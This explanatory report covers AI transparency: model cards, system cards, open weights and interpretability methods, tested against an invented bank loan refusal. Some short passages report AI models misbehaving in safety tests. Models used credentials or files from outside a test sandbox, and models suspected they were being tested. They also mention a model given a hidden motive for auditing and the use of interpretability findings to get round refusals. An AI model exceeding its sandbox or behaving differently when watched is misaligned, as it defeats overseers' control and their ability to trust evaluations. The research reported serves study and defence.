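# Transparency and traceability of AI decisions: what model cards and open weights show, and what tracing a decision would require

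## What people want to know when they ask for transparency

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can find out how an AI system's makers built it, what it does and who answers for it. Ethics guidelines, company policies and laws use the word for very different things. Developers are often called transparent for publishing a model card, which is a document about a model, or for releasing open weights, the numbers inside a model, for anyone to download. A person whom a bank has just refused a loan wants an account of that one decision. Giving one depends on traceability, which means that a linked record exists of everything that went into the decision, leading back to its causes and to the people responsible.

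### Models, systems and the people around them

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its developer, the organisation that trains it, creates this function through a training procedure rather than writing it by hand. The procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the outputs fit the training data well. After training, these numbers determine how the model behaves. A language model takes in text and produces text one word or word fragment at a time.

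A bank or public agency runs a model as part of an AI system, which also includes instructions, retrieved documents, tools, filters, rules and people. Suppose such a system handles applications. Software extracts the text from the papers an applicant sends in. A search program finds passages in the organisation's own files that look relevant, such as the rules for this type of case. The software combines the standing instructions, the applicant's details and the retrieved passages into one long text and passes it to the language model, which writes a recommendation and usually some reasons. Other software may check the recommendation against fixed rules, and then an employee accepts or overrides it. The model's weights can stay the same from one applicant to the next. Most of the differences between cases are in the text that the software put together, which the model's developer may never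 see.

The organisation that uses an AI system to do its work is the deployer. The EU's AI Act also uses this term, but it says "provider" where engineers would say "developer". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. One organisation can hold both roles. A bank that builds a loan system around another company's model, and runs it under the bank's own name, is both a provider and a deployer under these definitions. The model's developer knows how the training went, while the bank knows, or could know, what data the system received on a given morning. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) already saw this gap between builders and deployers widening with the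 arrival of general-purpose models.

### Three questions behind one word

Requests for transparency mostly come down to one of these:

1. What kind of system is this? The answer covers its purpose, its training data, its usual errors and its limits, and it applies to every case the system handles.
2. What happened in this case? Here the answer is a set of facts about one event: which papers the system read, which version of which rule it retrieved, what the model wrote, who approved it.
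3. Why did it come out this way? An answer has to pick out causes, meaning the facts that would have changed the outcome had they been different.

An answer to one of these questions can look like an answer to another. If a bank publishes tests in which its system made mistakes in 2% of cases, a rejected applicant still can't tell whether their own refusal was a mistake. Even a complete record of the case may not explain the refusal, because it can list forty documents without showing which one mattered.

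The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar division in its voluntary guidance, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). There, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. These categories match the list above only loosely, because NIST's transparency covers both general facts about a system, such as its design choices and training data, and facts about a particular case, such as who made a decision after deployment.

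Other writers define these terms differently. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky treat explainability as a subset of transparency, whereas NIST lists the two side by side. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) reviewed a wide range of policy documents in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* and found that "interpretability" had at least two meanings. Sometimes it means only that people can understand the information they receive, and sometimes that an expert can follow cause and effect inside the model. A bank that promises "explainable AI" therefore commits itself to little until it says which question it will answer.

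### Who asks which question

The people affected by AI decisions usually have no technical training. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Twelve, mostly job-seekers and employment counsellors, heard about an algorithm that the Austrian employment agency had planned to use to score job-seekers' chances of finding work. The other twelve, mainly retired people and care workers, heard about a wristband that raises an alarm when its wearer falls. Each participant could question the researcher for 30 minutes and then had to vote on whether to adopt the system.

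The researchers sorted the questions into 26 types. Thirteen concern the system's setting and use, including the intention behind it, who is responsible for it, how somebody could misuse it and what it costs. None of these 13 appears in an earlier question bank that other researchers compiled from AI developers and designers, who concentrated on data, logic, outputs and errors. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the deployment, while those who saw low risks asked more about how the system worked.

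Only one of the 26 types is about a single case ("How would the system handle this case?"). The participants were voting on whether to introduce a system and had not yet been refused anything, so this doesn't show that people care little about single decisions. Someone who has received a refusal will presumably ask about that first. Participants also grew more confident after hearing the explanations but had trouble judging how much they had understood, so being satisfied with an explanation may not mean understanding it.

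Deployers need to know what they are buying, and for that they mostly need information about the system in general. Recital 72 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* page, says that deployers of high-risk systems should be able to understand how a system works, evaluate its functionality and comprehend its strengths and limitations. But the deployer's employees who sign off on individual results also need facts about each case. In the Austrian design, which never went live, a counsellor could override the algorithm's classification of a job-seeker but had to give a reason, which nobody could do well from a general description of the algorithm.

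An auditor who finds one bad decision wants to know how many others went wrong in the same way, which requires facts about many cases and enough knowledge of the system to say what connects them. Regulators have to check whether organisations obey the rules, and Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky group them with auditors as the people who need the most complete information. Nannini (2024), in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, reports the legal scholar Kaminski's argument that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already provides for this difference: individuals receive meaningful information about automated decisions, while regulators and outside experts get deeper access. There are also practical reasons for different levels of access. Affected people can be overwhelmed by detail, as Nannini points out, and companies will share trade secrets more readily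 with an inspector than with the public.

Courts usually encounter AI in disputes over past events, where they must establish what happened and who is responsible. Nannini cites litigation in the Netherlands against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, in which algorithms had played a part in closing drivers' accounts. The Amsterdam appeals court held in 2023 that the companies could not use trade secrets as grounds for refusing drivers access to their data.

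Williams and colleagues distinguish between information that an operator "pushes" out in advance to a general audience and information that a person "pulls" from the operator to understand or challenge something. This distinction explains much of the mismatch between what organisations publish and what people ask. General descriptions suit pushing, but facts about one decision do not, because nobody knows beforehand which decisions will be disputed. When someone does ask about a decision, the organisation can provide only the records it kept. The priorities of people who build AI systems also contribute to the mismatch. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky drew on 52 survey participants and seven interviewees who build these systems, and found that they focused mainly on accuracy and debugging, and much less on helping affected people understand decisions. The sample was small and everyone in it already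 worked on transparency, so builders in general may well give this even less attention.

### The official definition, and the objection that seeing is not knowing

Recital 27 of the AI Act treats traceability and explainability as parts of transparency, so an organisation that only publishes a description of its model has provided only part of the transparency the recital describes. Recitals give a legislature's reasons for a law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which introduces the Act's 2026 amendments, notes that recitals do not bind on their own, though courts and authorities read the binding articles in light of them. Before those amendments, the Act's list of 68 definitions did not include transparency, traceability or explainability.

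Williams and colleagues report that in 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI described traceability as being able to follow a system's data and the steps by which people develop and deploy it, usually with the help of written records. The word comes from logistics, where it refers to following goods through the steps of their production. The expert group's definition similarly covers the system and the processes behind it. A company could meet much of this definition by keeping careful records of training data and software releases, but still be unable to reconstruct what happened to one applicant on one day, because that requires records of the decision itself.

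Ananny and Crawford raised a more basic difficulty in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), a widely cited article. People sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. The article sets out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal for algorithms, and *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) restates several of them. One is that transparency assumes a system will stay the same while people examine it, although real systems keep changing. Another is that visibility can do harm, by weakening the people it exposes or by giving onlookers false confidence about something too complex for them to grasp.

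Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, point out that an organisation can share all its documents, procedures and code without becoming transparent if the relevant audience cannot understand them. They argue that accountability requires a critical audience, meaning people who are interested and able enough to find fault. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) applies this concern to large language models (LLMs), arguing that disclosure that doesn't inform people can give them a false sense of power, and that companies can misuse it to shift the burden of checking onto users.

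Ananny and Crawford's argument is convincing as a case against treating publication as sufficient. Williams and colleagues quote the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and co-authors, who similarly hold that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to demonstrate that a process is fair. The argument does not justify rejecting disclosure altogether, and Ananny and Crawford do not use it that way; they go on to sketch forms of accountability that start from transparency's limits. NIST concedes that a transparent system may be inaccurate or unfair, but adds that with an opaque system it is difficult even to find out. A disclosure should therefore be judged by what a particular person can learn from it that they could not learn before. Even an applicant who discovers exactly what went wrong may have no means of making the bank reopen the file, which is why Williams and colleagues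 hold that the ability to call an organisation to account gives the other concepts their force.

### An invented loan case

The following case is invented, so that every kind of disclosure faces the same test.

A person applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's AI system reads the applicant's papers and retrieves the lending policy. A language model inside the system then recommends refusal, with unstable employment as the stated reason. A loan officer confirms the recommendation, and the bank turns the applicant down.

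The applicant owes 1,520 a month on a monthly income of 4,000, a debt-to-income ratio of 38%. The lending policy limits this ratio, but the system has retrieved an expired version that sets the limit at 35%. That allows debts of 1,400 a month, which puts the applicant 120 over. The applicant is 80 under the current limit of 40%, which allows 1,600.

The stated reason covers none of this. An applicant who believed it would argue about employment, perhaps send in a new contract, and leave the mistake uncorrected. The facts also do not prove that the bank should have granted the loan. The applicant's employment may be unstable, and a bank can turn down someone whose debts are within the limit. The system certainly used a rule no longer in force. Whether that rule changed the recommendation and whether the officer checked the policy before confirming it are separate questions.

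Suppose the applicant suspects something is wrong. The model's developer might point to a published document about the model, or let anyone download the weights. The bank might produce a record of the decision, or let the applicant question the system. Which of these would reveal the expired policy?

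## Model cards and system cards: what they tell and what they cannot

The applicant will probably start with a document by the model's developer, since it is publicly available on the web. It will not mention the expired lending policy, because its writers never saw the bank's files. This is hardly a fault, since developers write model cards, and the longer system cards that grew out of them, to answer general questions about a model. Some of those questions cannot be answered by studying one decision at a time.

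### The original proposal

In 2018 developers were releasing models for use in medicine, hiring and policing with very little documentation, and systematic errors came to light only after people had suffered from them. Commercial face recognition, for instance, made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Makers of electronic components, by contrast, published datasheets that showed how each part performed under different test conditions. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed something similar for AI: a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. It has nine parts:

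1. Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is and what type.
2. Intended use: the purposes and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and surroundings (such as lighting) that may affect performance.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance, and the threshold at which a score becomes a decision.
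5. Evaluation data: what the developer tested the model on, and why.
6. Training data: as much as the developer can disclose.
7. Quantitative analyses: the test results, separately for each factor and for combinations of factors.
8. Ethical considerations: risks, sensitive data and what the developer did about them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests.

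Mitchell and colleagues particularly emphasize reporting results by group. Suppose a model misjudges 40 out of 1,000 people, an error rate of 4%. If 900 of the 1,000 belong to one group and the model misjudges 18 of them, that group's error rate is 2%. The other 22 errors fall on the remaining 100 people, whose error rate is 22%. A buyer who sees only the average can't see this difference, and neither can the people in the smaller group.

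Figures for single groups can also hide a problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which a Black woman accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. They missed that the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so separate figures for women and for Black people would have looked fine.

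Two sample cards show what such results look like. One describes a smile detector whose "smiling" labels were wrong more often for older men than for other groups. The detector also missed many real smiles among men as a whole. The other card describes software that scores online comments for "toxicity". The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A card for the first version would therefore have misinformed users of the fifth. The toxicity card also includes a warning against using the software to judge specific individuals.

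Most of the readers Mitchell and colleagues had in mind choose models or build products with them. They also listed policymakers and, last, affected people, who might use a card "to pursue remedies", but they did not work out how. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones. They wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside model cards.

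### From two pages to 319

People use a large language model for many tasks, including contracts, software and medical questions, so its developer cannot simply test it on one intended use, as the developer of a smile detector can. The 2018 model card template also has no dedicated place for safety tests and risk assessments, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out. Leading developers now publish system cards, which add safety tests and safeguards to the description of the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and found large differences in scope, depth and structure. OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety evaluations, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card gave the most detailed account of system-level behaviour.

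Model cards and system cards have become very long. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi. He reviews such cards regularly and still skipped parts of this one.

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 covers two versions of one underlying model. Fable is for general use and blocks most high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to approved organisations. According to thezvi's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the card summarises the training, reports tests of the model's dangerous capabilities and conduct, and assesses the model's welfare. One conduct test examined whether the model would publish harmful content to public software registries.

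Some of the content is informative and unflattering. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic also reported that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. But thezvi complains that readers cannot tell what higher result would have crossed the company's danger threshold.

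It is uncertain how far test results carry over to ordinary use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Both new versions also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

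Such a card omits everything that a bank adds later. Anthropic describes the contents of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 as "a set of pre-deployment evaluations". At that stage there is no lending policy, applicant or loan officer.

It can even be unclear afterwards which model answered. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic serves an answer from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 instead. A loan application should not trigger those filters, but the example shows that even with an accurate published description of substitutions, only a record of the particular exchange can show whether one occurred.

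### What developers fill in and what they leave out

Most models come with far less than 319 pages of documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 it held 74,970 model repositories. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The average card was 191 words long.

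The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they built their models but mostly left out how well the models worked and where they failed. A keyword search doesn't distinguish a useful section from an empty one, so the figures probably overstate how informative the cards are. Developers who reported test results tended to give a single figure for the whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had hoped to end. Software automatically generated about 85% of the sections on environmental impact.

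These figures are four years old, but the pattern has lasted. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined 100 more recent cards and found that technical categories appeared in over 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) describes a check of the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Of the generators that had a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. The study warns that a missing section does not prove that safeguards are missing, so an outsider cannot tell whether a developer has no safeguards or has not documented them.

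Readers often cannot check the test results that developers report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 50,461 results from public sources, and 96.5% of them lack at least one detail a reader would need to repeat the test.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) assessed companies rather than documents, scoring 13 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the resources that went into the model (34), the model and its release (30), and its use and effects (36). Two team members scored each indicator independently, and the companies could contest the results. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

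The mean score was 40.69, which the paper rounds down to 40 and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds up to 41. The mean had been 58 a year earlier, but the whole fall can't be attributed to growing secrecy because the indicators and the group of companies also changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Others became stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised. Four companies new to the index averaged 21.5, and without them the mean would have been about 49.

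Some companies did become less transparent. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. It is unclear how much of the 17-point fall comes from cases like this. The earlier comparison was more reliable in this respect because *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. The 2025 edition seems to be the latest, since the Brazilian magazine Exame still treated its results as current in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

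Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, although a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability being tested. Only four companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report more on capabilities than on risks because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could invite lawsuits.

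Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and components. Many low-scoring companies publish model cards or technical reports, but Wan and colleagues conclude that these documents generally lack essential facts about the model.

### Which documents the law requires, and who may read them

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act now makes parts of this documentation compulsory for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request. They must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models under free and open-source licences are exempt from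 the first two requirements unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance, includes a standard form for these facts that marks who should receive each one. Signatories that provide the most capable models also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. They need to publish a summary only as far as this helps assess or reduce systemic risks. Much of the most detailed material therefore goes to a regulator.

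California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, enacted in 2025, relies more on publication. A developer of a very large model must publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one, covering, for example, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. Developers can include all this in a system card and may withhold some details, for example to protect trade secrets. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

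In the loan case, the bank built its own system around another company's model, so under the AI Act it can expect the second kind of document. The applicant can read the summary of training content and perhaps a report on catastrophic risks required by California law. Neither concerns lending policies. The AI Act covers individual events separately, through its logging requirements for high-risk systems.

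### From general properties to a single case

One might hope that all these gaps are temporary and that a sufficiently thorough card would one day explain a refusal. There is an argument that it could not:

1. A card describes general properties of a model, or of a model with its safeguards, which the developer measured over many test cases.
2. A decision comes from a whole AI system in one situation, with particular instructions, documents and people.
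3. The general properties fit more than one account of what happened in that situation.
4. So a card, however complete, cannot settle what happened in a case or why it came out as it did.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The system might handle a second application with the same income, debts and papers an hour later, after someone has removed the expired policy from the files. The model and its card would be the same, but the system would retrieve a limit of 40% instead of the 35% it retrieved for the first applicant. Anything a reader deduces from the card about the retrieved limit must apply to both applicants, so it would be wrong for one of them.

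The premise does not hold for every general property, though. Liang and colleagues found cards that state a maximum input length, such as 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). A model with that limit cannot have taken in more than 1,024 tokens when it produced the refusal. Likewise, a true statement that a system never receives applicants' postcodes would establish that the postcode played no direct part in any applicant's decision. A property without exceptions can rule out some explanations of a case, but it does not show which of the remaining explanations is correct, and most of the properties that cards report have exceptions.

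So the conclusion needs a small correction, because a card can sometimes show what did not happen. Ruling things out this way would very rarely be enough to establish what did happen.

Documenting the whole system instead of just the model doesn't help much either. *EvalCards* discusses an older format, the FactSheet, which describes an AI service that may combine several models. The bank could write one for its loan system, listing the policy files and how often someone updates them. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) goes further and proposes a "living document" that tracks a system's security flaws, hazards and fixes across versions. From documents like these, the applicant could at least infer that the system might have used an expired policy. To show that it did, the bank would have to keep records of its decisions, including which version of the policy the system retrieved for each applicant.

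The most the applicant could realistically learn from the developer's card is that the model sometimes gives reasons that do not match what influenced its answer. That would be a fair ground for doubting "unstable employment", but equally for doubting every other reason the model wrote that year, including the correct ones. The bank's own card might state that the system applies the current lending policy. In this case the statement would be false, and an applicant who believed it would stop checking which policy the system had applied.

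A perfect score on the Transparency Index would not change this, because none of its 100 indicators covers what happened in a particular decision. The closest one is whether users can see the intermediate text that a model generates before answering, and in the loan case the user is the bank rather than the applicant.

### What cards are good for

A defender of cards can accept the whole argument and reply that cards were made for other purposes. They set expectations, help buyers choose, expose developers to liability for false statements and help investigators decide where to look. This reply is mostly right, although some of the four uses are less certain than others.

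Expectations come first because without them it is hard to call anything a failure. If the bank has stated in writing that its system applies the current policy, applying an expired one breaches that commitment. The statement that misled the applicant becomes useful once somebody has a record to compare it with.

Experimental evidence suggests that cards affect which models people choose. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or only a few lines, and compared their downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, so providers have little excuse for leaving sections empty. More downloads do not mean better choices, however. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research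 that found a significant gap between the performance providers claim and how their models perform in independent use. A bank should treat a card as a reason to run its own tests with its own policies, including out-of-date ones.

Liability gives developers a reason to be accurate. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and under the AI Act the Commission can fine a provider that answers its requests with incorrect or misleading information. A bank may also have a claim under its contract if a model falls short of the developer's description. Enforcing any of these requires someone to check the developer's statements and prove that one is false. Liability also gives developers a motive to write vaguely or leave a section out.

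A good card shortens an investigator's search. If the developer's tests show that a model rarely notices when a retrieved document is out of date, the investigator will check the dates on the policy first. But the investigator needs the right edition of the card. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days. The corrections included an error in the description of one result and the wrong model name on several charts. A bank that relied on a card when it bought a model should keep a dated copy.

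Perhaps the best argument for model cards is that they can show patterns that a complete record of one refusal cannot. Finding that a system wrongly refuses 22% of one group and 2% of another requires comparing many cases, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted this kind of result on every card. An applicant in the first group who reads the figure has a much better reason to demand a review.

Since the uses are so different, it makes sense to decide who a document is for before deciding what goes into it. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) recommend this in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has published draft recommendations on what companies should disclose, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include Partnership on AI, so they have a stake in the approach. They borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information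 is material if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. Benchmark results may be material to a researcher or a customer but matter little to an investor. They also ask for regular publication in comparable formats, which would make it easier to see whether a company had quietly stopped disclosing something.

Their advice would improve most cards, and it also helps explain why the applicant learns so little from them. They give investors, governments, civil society organisations and AI researchers as examples of readers. They also mention individual users and business customers, but an applicant refused by a bank is neither. The applicant needs to know which version of the lending policy the system retrieved, and a report written for everyone on a fixed schedule would not include that.

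## Open weights: what an outsider can learn from the parameters

Suppose the developer of the bank's model has also released its weights. The applicant, or more realistically an engineer helping them, can now download the model and run it instead of just reading about it. How much they can learn depends on what else the developer released and how well anyone can interpret billions of numbers.

### Degrees of openness

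The developer of an open-weights model publishes the parameters and enough software to run the model. The developer may keep the training data and code secret, and the licence may prohibit some uses.

"Open-source AI" is a stricter term than "open weights". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Under the definition, a developer who releases only the weights may not call them "Open Source weights".

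The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release training data only if they can legally share it. For the rest, such as patients' records, they have to describe where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it.

A full release includes the training data as well as the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, releases both for its OLMo models. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that supports organisations' open-source offices, list OLMo, Pythia and Amber as examples of open-source AI. The better-known Llama, Mixtral and Granite models do not meet the definition of open-source AI, although anyone can download them.

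| What an outsider can do | Online service only | Open weights | Open-source AI | Full release with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model privately | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test it without limits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep one fixed version | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read its internal activity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train it further | Only if the developer offers this | Yes, within the licence | Yes | Yes |
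| Train an equivalent model from the start | No | No | Yes, at great cost | Yes, at great cost |
| Search the training data | No | No | Only the shareable part | Yes |

### The case for a download

Outsiders get most of the benefit of an open model from the weights alone. An engineer who has downloaded them can test the model without anyone's permission, whereas a company that offers a model only over the internet decides who may test it and how many questions they may send. The engineer could run the bank's model on 100,000 invented loan applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and the bank would not have to share any real applicant's records. Another team could then repeat the test on the identical model, which makes a false result much easier to expose.

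A downloaded model also stays the same, so the engineer can still run it after the developer releases a new version, while people who use an online service may not notice that the company has replaced the model. Only people who hold a copy have this protection, though, and a public file doesn't prove that the bank ran it on the day of the refusal.

Openness also creates a risk. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside models. It warns that someone who has access to a model and knows which internal mechanism makes it refuse dangerous requests can write requests that avoid triggering that mechanism. The paper argues for publishing such findings carefully rather than restricting the research, because outside scrutiny also uncovers failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

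### Why nobody can read weights like a program

The bank's loan system may contain ordinary code, such as a line that rejects any application with debts above 40% of income. A programmer can find that line and work out what it will do to any applicant. A language model's weights contain no such line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the strategies a model learns in training are spread over the billions of computations it performs for every word it writes.

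The strategies a model learns can look unlike anything a programmer would write. To add 36 and 59, Claude computes a rough total along one path and the exact last digit along another, then combines them. Nobody designed this procedure, and Anthropic's researchers discovered it only by examining the model while it ran.

The model's parts are hard to label one by one. The smallest parts are neurons, each of which computes a single number. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a typical neuron has many seemingly unrelated functions. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. A neuron that is active when the model processes a loan application may also be active when it processes recipes and poems.

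The weights do not include the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes from each applicant's text. Anyone who wants to know what happened inside the model during a particular refusal therefore has to run it on the text from that case.

### Following an answer through the model

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces their method, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between a text and the word the model writes next.

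1. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original but uses "features" in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and each often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them.
2. They run a text through both models. Where the replacement deviates from the original, they add a correction that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves from word to word, without explaining them.
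3. They calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the output, draw the result as a graph and remove the minor connections.
4. They group related features by hand and give each group a name.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Features can have very specific meanings. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant.

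The simplest example of a graph concerns the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin", which it could have memorised from a similar sentence. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", alongside a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features found using a question about Oakland. The prompt still contained "Dallas", but the model now answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real, because a purely memorised answer would not have changed.

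Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published their successes, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. Some of their checks are weaker than they look, because certain effects agree with the graph by construction. They rely most on changes in the model's final output, as in the Sacramento example. Understanding a graph took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

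Outsiders could not repeat the study on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are not public. But two months later, Anthropic released software that draws such graphs for popular open-weights models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

### The best results of 2026

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the labelling that earlier work did by hand. It measures what activates each feature and what the feature affects, groups similar features, and has a language model write and score a description of each group. It recovered understandable mechanisms on tasks that people had already analysed by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weights model, it also found groups of features responsible for harmful advice that the model gave after users got around its safeguards.

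Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating activations into sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of its information. In one test, the researchers gave a model a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Auditors who used the method identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without it.

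That is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. The descriptions also sometimes include details that are not in the original text, so Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries not to rely on single claims. This is a sensible way to learn what a model tends to do, but a rejected applicant needs a reliable claim about one decision.

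Researchers have also become better at changing information inside a model. According to Techno-Science's *Forschende untersuchen das Gehirn einer KI und manipulieren ihre Antwort*, researchers used a method called DISCOVER to replace a number inside GPT-OSS, an open-weights model from OpenAI, without changing the question. The correct answer to −2 + 3 × −4 is −14. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of 3 with that of 8, it answered −34, which is correct for the altered sum. Across 31 kinds of edit, answers changed as expected in 90.3% of cases on average. All the tests used clearly defined tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and language, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on bank documents.

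A model can also be built to need less explaining afterwards. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, the model's internal state passes through a layer that represents these concepts, and the score of each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which is evidence that an understandable model need not be a weak one. However, the sum does not show how earlier layers arrived at the concepts, and it cannot help someone whose bank uses a model built without such a layer.

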